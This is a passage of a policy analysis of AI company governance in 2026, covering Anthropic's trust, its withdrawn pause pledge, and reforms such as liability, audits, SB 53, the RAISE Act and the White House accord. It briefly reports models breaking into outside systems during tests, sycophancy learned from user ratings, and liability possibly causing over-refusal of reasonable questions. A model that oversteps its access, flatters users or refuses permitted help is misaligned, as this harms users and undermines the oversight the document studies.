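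The founders' voting majority could also help them refuse to launch a product. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that Anthropic described its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned that its structure might lead to decisions that hurt the share price. Public shareholders can't replace the Amodeis for delaying a profitable product or for rushing one out, and only the trust's four directors have the votes to stop them.

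### Who the trustees are and what they have done

The trust has five seats, and four were filled when Anthropic published its prospectus. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on national security, joined in October.

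Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees now choose their own successors. Only Shah remains from the original group, which also included Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. None of the current trustees built their career in AI safety, although Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants the trust to have. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

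A former central banker has made unpopular decisions under pressure from markets and politicians, and that experience may be as useful to a trustee as knowing how a model works. But none of the four trustees could easily tell whether Anthropic's engineers had tested a model properly, and the public record does not show that the trust has its own technical staff.

The trustees' known work is mostly choosing directors and new trustees. In 2023, Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and it gave the trust that right before the deadline. This transferred real power, since investors and founders had to accept fewer seats. The people the trust chose come mainly from business and government. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a critic's complaint that at least one of them had shown no concern with existential risk, and that fundraising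 and competition drive the company's decisions more than formal safeguards do.

There is no publicly known case of the trust overruling Anthropic's managers, either before or after the November listing. The trustees may have changed decisions through private advice, agreed with the managers, or been passive, and the public record would look the same in each case. The trust makes no regular public filings, so the best evidence would probably come from former trustees, former directors or court testimony, as it did at OpenAI. The trust has shown that it can fill most of the board's seats, but not that it can win a serious dispute with the founders.

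### The limited release of Mythos

The trust's closest thing to a visible safety decision is its trustees' reported support for the limited release of Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced a preview of the model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in April 2026. The company kept it off general sale and gave access to selected technology companies and groups that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

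By limiting Mythos, Anthropic gave up sales to most of its customers while it had the stronger product. The limits also had some commercial advantages. Announcing a model too dangerous to sell widely is good publicity, and a company short of computing power may not have been able to serve everyone who wanted it. Even so, the limits kept a powerful hacking tool away from many people who might have misused it.

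The trustees' support is much weaker evidence about the trust, because they were agreeing to a cautious release that managers had proposed. Their agreement doesn't show whether the trust would have insisted on the same limits if managers had preferred a general release.

Anthropic has since found a way to sell the technology more widely. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 9 November the company released one new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Organisations must pass a verification programme for cybersecurity or biomedical research to use Mythos. The restriction now applies only to Mythos, so its value depends on how well Anthropic's safeguards stop Fable's users from getting the same dangerous help.

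### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy sorted models into safety levels and set required safeguards for each. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's newsletter, quotes its central promise, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the safeguards fell behind. One longtime critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering toward them.

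The promise mattered because it committed Anthropic to pausing whatever its competitors did, even if a less careful rival took some of its customers.

Anthropic withdrew the commitment on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the commitment, Anthropic said it would publish safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

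Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone if it stopped training models while its competitors continued. If it paused alone, the most advanced models would come from developers that might take less care, and Anthropic's safety researchers would have weaker models to study. The company also argued that it could not provide some safeguards for later models without help from governments and the rest of the industry. A promise it could not keep might have been worse than an honest description of what it would do.

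Critics reply that a promise to pause is only useful if it applies when pausing would hurt the company's business. A company with a long lead can delay a model for a month and lose few customers. The new condition releases Anthropic from its commitment in a close race, when the temptation to skimp on safety is strongest. It also leaves Anthropic to judge whether it has a significant lead, and managers who want to launch have a reason to think their rivals are close behind.

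Both sides have a point, but the critics are more persuasive about the value of the original promise. Anthropic made it in 2023 even though competitors were already racing, then changed it as its models became more capable and the promise became more burdensome to keep. An earlier version of the policy said that the board would approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees should have had a chance to comment. The public record contains no objection from them, and consultation would not have given them a veto.

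The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic announced Mythos six weeks later. Nothing public shows that the old rule would have delayed it, and the company chose a cautious release though it was not required to. But the episode makes it hard to treat any voluntary safety framework as a firm limit, even at a company whose staff believed in it.

### Pauses without a promise

Anthropic did pause some work later that year. After admitting that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, it stopped external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to a post it published on 31 August. It also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

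These decisions support Anthropic's claim that it can act cautiously without a fixed rule. But they were narrower than the pause described in the 2023 policy, which was supposed to stop training before safeguards fell behind. The company instead suspended particular kinds of training and testing after something had gone wrong. Managers chose when to stop and when to resume, and no public account describes the trust taking part in either choice.

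In September, Amodei went further and called for the whole industry to slow down. According to Observer, he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

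Evaluators embedded in Anthropic could give the trustees some of the information they lack. They can see test results and plans before a launch, while trustees may hear about them only from managers. If the evaluators reported directly to the trustees, the trust would get technical advice independent of the people asking for approval. But evaluators can't stop a release, and their value will depend on who appoints them, what they can see and whether they can publish a warning that Anthropic dislikes.

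Amodei's other steps require nothing of Anthropic until competitors or governments join in. They are also hard to reconcile with the company's business plan. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic must use its own models to speed up the development of their successors, or lose to rivals that do. A company that believes this can still sincerely want everyone to slow down, but it has a strong reason not to do so first.

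Anthropic made all these decisions before its shares had a daily market price. A pause now would affect that price immediately, and the rules on when insiders can sell could add to the pressure not to pause. The Legal 500 reports that certain employees, directors and officers could sell some shares from the first day of trading and larger amounts after the company's earnings announcements, while founders could sell a portion after first-quarter results. If Anthropic's safety staff ask for a long delay just before one of those dates, many of their colleagues will have an immediate financial reason to hope the board refuses.

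## Proposals for keeping incentives and public benefit together

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause once keeping it became expensive, and nobody outside the company could prevent the withdrawal. Most reform proposals try to make restraint depend less on a company's goodwill. Some would give more power to the people inside a company who can refuse a profitable release, or would change what managers gain from one. Others would give more power to courts, auditors or governments. A board can adopt the internal reforms quickly, but a later board can usually drop them as quickly.

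### Control bodies that can check what they are told

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but its members are part-time directors who learn about dangers mainly from the managers they oversee. Not For Private Gain proposes that the OpenAI Foundation appoint an independent chief executive who knows how to oversee the company. It also asks whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. With a few engineers, the committee could read incident logs itself. It could also use its own lawyer to advise on whether its contract lets it stop a training run, because OpenAI Group's lawyers have to protect the company's interests on that question.

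Having more Foundation directors who don't sit on OpenAI Group's board would also help. If six of the 11 stayed off it, they could replace the company's directors without the votes of anyone who sits on both boards. The state agreements required only two such directors, so the Foundation would have to choose to have more, or a new settlement would have to require it.

Directors who are independent of a company attend fewer of its meetings and learn less about what it is doing. Independence also doesn't give them power over the staff. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman did not work at OpenAI, and most employees still took his side. Better staffing would help a governing body find problems and explain its decisions, but engineers could still threaten to leave.

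A published record of interventions would at least show whether a control body uses its powers. For example, Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The Federal Reserve offers a precedent by publishing minutes three weeks after each meeting and full transcripts about five years later. Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, worked under this rule as Fed chair.

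Publicity can make people more guarded. Some economists found that Fed officials voiced less disagreement once they knew transcripts would become public. An AI company also has good reason to keep a security flaw secret until it has fixed the flaw. But a short entry, published after a few months, could record which model was involved, what the committee asked for and what managers did, without quoting anyone or helping an attacker.

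### Paying managers for safety

A board can make part of an executive's pay depend on safety, so that she loses money by rushing a launch. After hackers linked to China and Russia had broken into its systems, Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans.

A board that ties managers' pay to safety has to choose what to measure, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a builder shows how that choice can go wrong. If the company rewards managers for few reported incidents, they gain when incidents go unreported. If it rewards them for completed tests, they may choose easy ones. Safety pay works better when it is tied to promises that anyone can measure, such as giving a research team a stated share of the company's computing power.

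A board could instead make executives wait several years before selling their shares, and take the shares back if a release causes serious harm. The board would then not need to measure safety on launch day. This would also matter more to Anthropic's founders than a safety bonus, because a $10 million bonus would equal only 0.05% of the roughly $20 billion in shares that each held at the offer price.

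### Limits on engagement targets and user ratings

Companies could also stop rewarding whatever brings users back. They could ban targets for how long people spend with a chatbot, keep ratings from sensitive conversations out of training, and test separately how a model treats vulnerable users. These rules would address the sycophancy that Williams and colleagues produced by training a model on user approval.

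Discarding the ratings that reward harm would not be enough to make a model careful. In the earlier arithmetic, 2 users in 100 rewarded a model for encouraging something harmful. If the developer discards their ratings, a model that encourages those 2 users and one that cautions them both average 1 from the other 98. Training no longer rewards harm, but it does not favor caution either, so the developer has to reward caution directly.

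OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch, but it enforces that promise itself. California went further with a 2025 law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users every three hours to take a break if the operators know they are minors. People harmed by a violation can sue. Legislators removed an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards designed to keep users engaged, so the law addresses some of the dangers of heavy use, but companies still have an incentive to encourage it.

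A complete ban on training from ratings would go too far, because users catch rude or useless answers that no tester thought of. Engagement rules are easy to get around. If managers can no longer set targets for hours of use, they can set targets for subscription renewals, which dependent users also help to meet.

### Capping the prize

Investors preferred ordinary shares to OpenAI's profit cap. They would give up less under a windfall clause, in which a company promises to give away part of any profits above a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output, or more than $1 trillion a year. Signing costs little now because no company's profits are close to that. A contract with a charity would make the promise enforceable, since the charity could sue for the money.

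Sharing the winnings might also lead competing laboratories to take more care, since the teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues did so when they minded less about losing. If all the laboratories signed a clause to share the winnings, they might mind losing less, but they also compete for prestige and influence, which a contract can't divide.

The clause would do almost nothing about everyday harms, because a company could earn billions from a chatbot that makes teenagers dependent on it and still be far below the threshold.

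Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has suggested another way for the public to share in the gains, in which several AI companies would each give the federal government 5% of their equity. At OpenAI's latest valuation, its 5% would be worth $62.5 billion. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether it would issue new shares or use existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. The government would also profit from the growth of companies it may need to restrain, a problem California already has.

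### Making companies pay for more of the harm

In the two-firm example, a firm must bear more than 62.5% of the harm before testing is its better choice regardless of what its rival does. Liability raises that share by letting injured people sue without needing a board or regulator to agree. A company also can't cancel the law as it can its own policy. The families suing OpenAI are already testing how far existing law goes.

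The share of the harm a company bears depends on how often victims win and how much they receive. If they win half the time, courts have to award 125% of the harm in successful cases to make the company bear 62.5% on average. If they win one time in five, the awards have to be more than three times the harm. Many victims will never sue because they can't tell which model was involved, as when a pensioner loses her savings to a fraudulent letter. Legislators could compensate for this by allowing punitive damages or by requiring developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate.

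Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. A developer able to raise $200 billion could cover at most a fifth of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. The law could require insurance, as it does for American nuclear plants, and insurers would then have a reason to inspect safeguards before anything went wrong, though they would struggle to set premiums for a disaster that has never happened.

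Heavier liability may also make models refuse reasonable questions about medicine or law, which would hurt people who can't afford a professional. The race experiment suggested that liability may change behaviour less reliably than the arithmetic implies.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

Courts and control bodies need to know what a company did. Auditors can check the company's claims from time to time, while embedded evaluators can watch tests as they happen. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators.

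The companies could have improved their written controls considerably. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could have made much of the improvement by copying one another's frameworks. The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed their rules.

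A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one. After the Enron scandal, Congress gave committees of independent directors the job of hiring financial auditors and created a public board to inspect the audit firms. AI auditors have no equivalent inspector and, as Toner told the Senate, no agreed test of whether a model is safe. They could still check simpler matters, such as whether OpenAI's monitors were running during a hacking test.

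Evaluators also need an official right to see confidential information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* describes how OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly sharing such information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers believe the company fired them for their safety advocacy. OpenAI denies this and says there was a further breach of trust. The researchers' open letter calls for safety auditing, which OpenAI says it strongly supports. Whoever is right about the dismissals, staff would have less reason to pass on documents informally if an evaluator could already read them.

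### Agreements that a state can enforce

OpenAI's restructuring agreements let California and Delaware enforce promises that would otherwise be voluntary. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is keeping them. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI compliant with five of the 20 conditions and presumed it compliant with eight more. For the other seven, it either doubted compliance or was still waiting to see. OpenAI has since met one of those seven by appointing Christiano. The group is a critic of OpenAI, but much of its uncertainty came from secrecy about the contracts and the company's meetings with officials.

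California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, so the state doesn't have to rely on OpenAI to explain the technology. The state would be in a stronger position if the agreement also set penalties. Penalties can be large, but they may come years after the order they enforce. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission.

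This remedy also applies to few companies. The two states had bargaining power because a charity controlled OpenAI's business. Anthropic, Google and xAI had no charity to restructure, so a state would probably need to sue them to get similar terms. California's current case against OpenAI could end in a similar settlement, this time with penalties.

### State laws and the White House accord

Legislators can bind every large developer at once. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine equals about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

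A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" in the rules for important decisions, including whether to pause development. They also report that the frameworks California requires must cover models used inside a company. OpenAI's newer framework mostly leaves those models out, which gives California's officials reason to ask whether it complies.

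New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. Companies complain about different rules in each state, and some want Congress to pre-empt (override) state laws. A single national law could be simpler and stronger, but pre-emption without strong federal duties would remove the few binding rules that exist.

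President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of control: companies monitor their models during training and use, a separate internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor tests them, and a committee of independent directors reviews the results. The accord has no penalties or supervising agency. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method.

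| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from January 2027 |
| Main duties | Internal controls, outside audits and a board committee | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish safety rules; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
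| Who can act on a breach | The company | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The accord goes further than California's SB 53 on outside auditing, because SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, but SB 53 is stronger on enforcement. The obvious improvement would be to combine them, requiring companies to hire an auditor and penalizing those that ignore the findings. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, includes provisions on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers.

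Voluntary schemes can also be secret. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June order encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the confidential framework behind the reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If the framework stays private, outsiders cannot tell whether a review was thorough or whether the government was lenient with a favoured company.

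Defenders of voluntary rules argue that technology changes faster than legislation, and they have a point about laws that rely on testing a model before release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, explain that users can make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more computing time. They cite a small open model that matched a much larger one when given extra computing time to answer. They want regulators to oversee companies, models and the systems built on them. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, but their proposal would add scrutiny of their employer. Rules about who can stop a test or see an incident report would also go out of date more slowly than a list of dangerous capabilities.

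### Slowing down together

An agreement among AI companies to slow down would address each company's fear of losing customers to rivals if it slowed down alone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms of cooperation between laboratories, from sharing incident reports and testing one another's models to pausing development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. A joint pause would be much more expensive than such testing and much harder to verify.

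An agreement between AI companies to pause development could also be illegal. Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers usually pay more and get less. A pause that delays new models looks like such an agreement, even if safety is the motive. Companies that lose a private antitrust case in the United States pay triple damages. Felstead argues that uncertainty about what the law allows may be enough to deter useful cooperation, and notes that Anthropic asked regulators to clarify it in 2024. The White House accord commits companies to meet regularly about safety standards, but a voluntary document can't give them immunity.

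Felstead proposes clearer guidance and legal protection for safety work, modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing. Under one such law, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture face only ordinary damages if they lose a case. Congress would probably need to pass a new law to protect a pause, since the existing one is meant to encourage research. The new law could limit protection to pauses that address a named danger, last for a fixed period and have a regulator's approval. Without those limits, the leading companies could use safety as an excuse to delay a cheaper competitor.

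The companies would also need a reason to keep the agreement. In the two-firm example, when each firm bears a quarter of the harm, one that secretly skips testing earns 60 instead of 45. The penalty for cheating has to be more than 15 if detection is certain, and more than 30 if the chance of detection is even. Embedded evaluators could raise that chance, but they couldn't do much about a Chinese developer that never signed. A treaty would need inspectors whom both governments trusted.

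A government could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering every company to slow down, because competitors would not need to make an agreement with each other. Mowshowitz quotes Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, who wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of employees at the leading laboratories. If she is right, a substantial minority of those employees asked for a policy that might reduce the value of their own shares.

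### Industry money against regulation

Binding laws have to get through legislatures that AI investors and executives are spending heavily to influence. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which is also an investor in OpenAI, together gave the network $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

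Critics find the Brockmans' donation hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public support for federal safety rules. Charlie Blaettler, whose group opposes Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation". Brockman had written in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". He also defended his giving in an interview with WIRED. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* reports his argument that OpenAI's mission is "bigger than companies" and that he wanted to support politicians who backed AI although it was unpopular. Leading the Future says it wants a "strong, responsible" national framework.

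OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that the Brockmans had acted personally, that it had never donated to a super PAC and that it did not direct Leading the Future. The company and the group may be less separate than this suggests. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes the head of an affiliated nonprofit, who named OpenAI as one of his funders and said that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future denied that it or its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had advised the group when it was starting but said he was no longer involved.

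The Brockmans had pledged another $25 million, but after OpenAI's employees objected, Brockman told them he no longer planned to give it and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, traced the staff's role through internal messages. These employees used their influence against political spending that might have protected the value of their shares, which is further evidence that superstakeholders don't always push for profit.

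Anthropic, by contrast, has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, part of a network that wants stronger safeguards and opposes pre-emption. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, while Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stronger safeguards, because a law requiring those it already has would cost it less than it would cost a rival without them.

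NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending on the 2026 midterm elections at more than $63 million and Leading the Future's at at least $54 million. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a New York congressional primary. Bores lost despite about $15 million in support from Public First. But according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

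Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Its biggest bet on a competitive general election race, in South Carolina, failed. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The spending may still work in Congress, where blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the group needs only a minority of senators who are willing to delay it. Voters' hostility to AI makes delay riskier for those senators. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

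### What each proposal might have changed

The judgements in this table assume that each company would have followed the rule in good faith, which makes them somewhat generous to the proposals.

| Proposal | Documented case | Would it plausibly have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Control body with its own staff, lawyers and separate directors | OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July 2026, days before the Hugging Face attack | Possibly, if the staff could see the earlier warnings and the SSC had power over internal tests |
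| Published record of interventions | The SSC's two formal delays of OpenAI models | No, but the public would have learned about them without a trial |
| Executive pay tied to safety | OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received far less computing power than promised | Plausibly, because the promised share was easy to measure |
| Limits on training from user approval | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Probably, since the new reward weakened the control on flattery |
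| Capped returns or a windfall clause | OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return in 2023 | No. The profit cap was already in place |
| Greater liability | OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued | Plausibly. A stronger threat of damages might have brought them sooner |
| Independent audits and embedded evaluators | Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during badly configured tests | Plausibly, if an evaluator had checked the set-up before the tests began |
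| Enforceable state agreement | xAI quietly gave up its benefit corporation status | Partly. A state could have objected, but Musk would still have controlled the company |
| State frontier AI laws | OpenAI reportedly squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week in 2024 | Possibly, if its published framework had promised more time, but the laws mainly cover catastrophic risks |
| Agreement to slow down together | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026 | Plausibly, because its main argument was that rivals would continue |
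| White House accord | Grok's sexualised images of real people | Probably not. The accord concentrates on hacking, weapons and loss of control |
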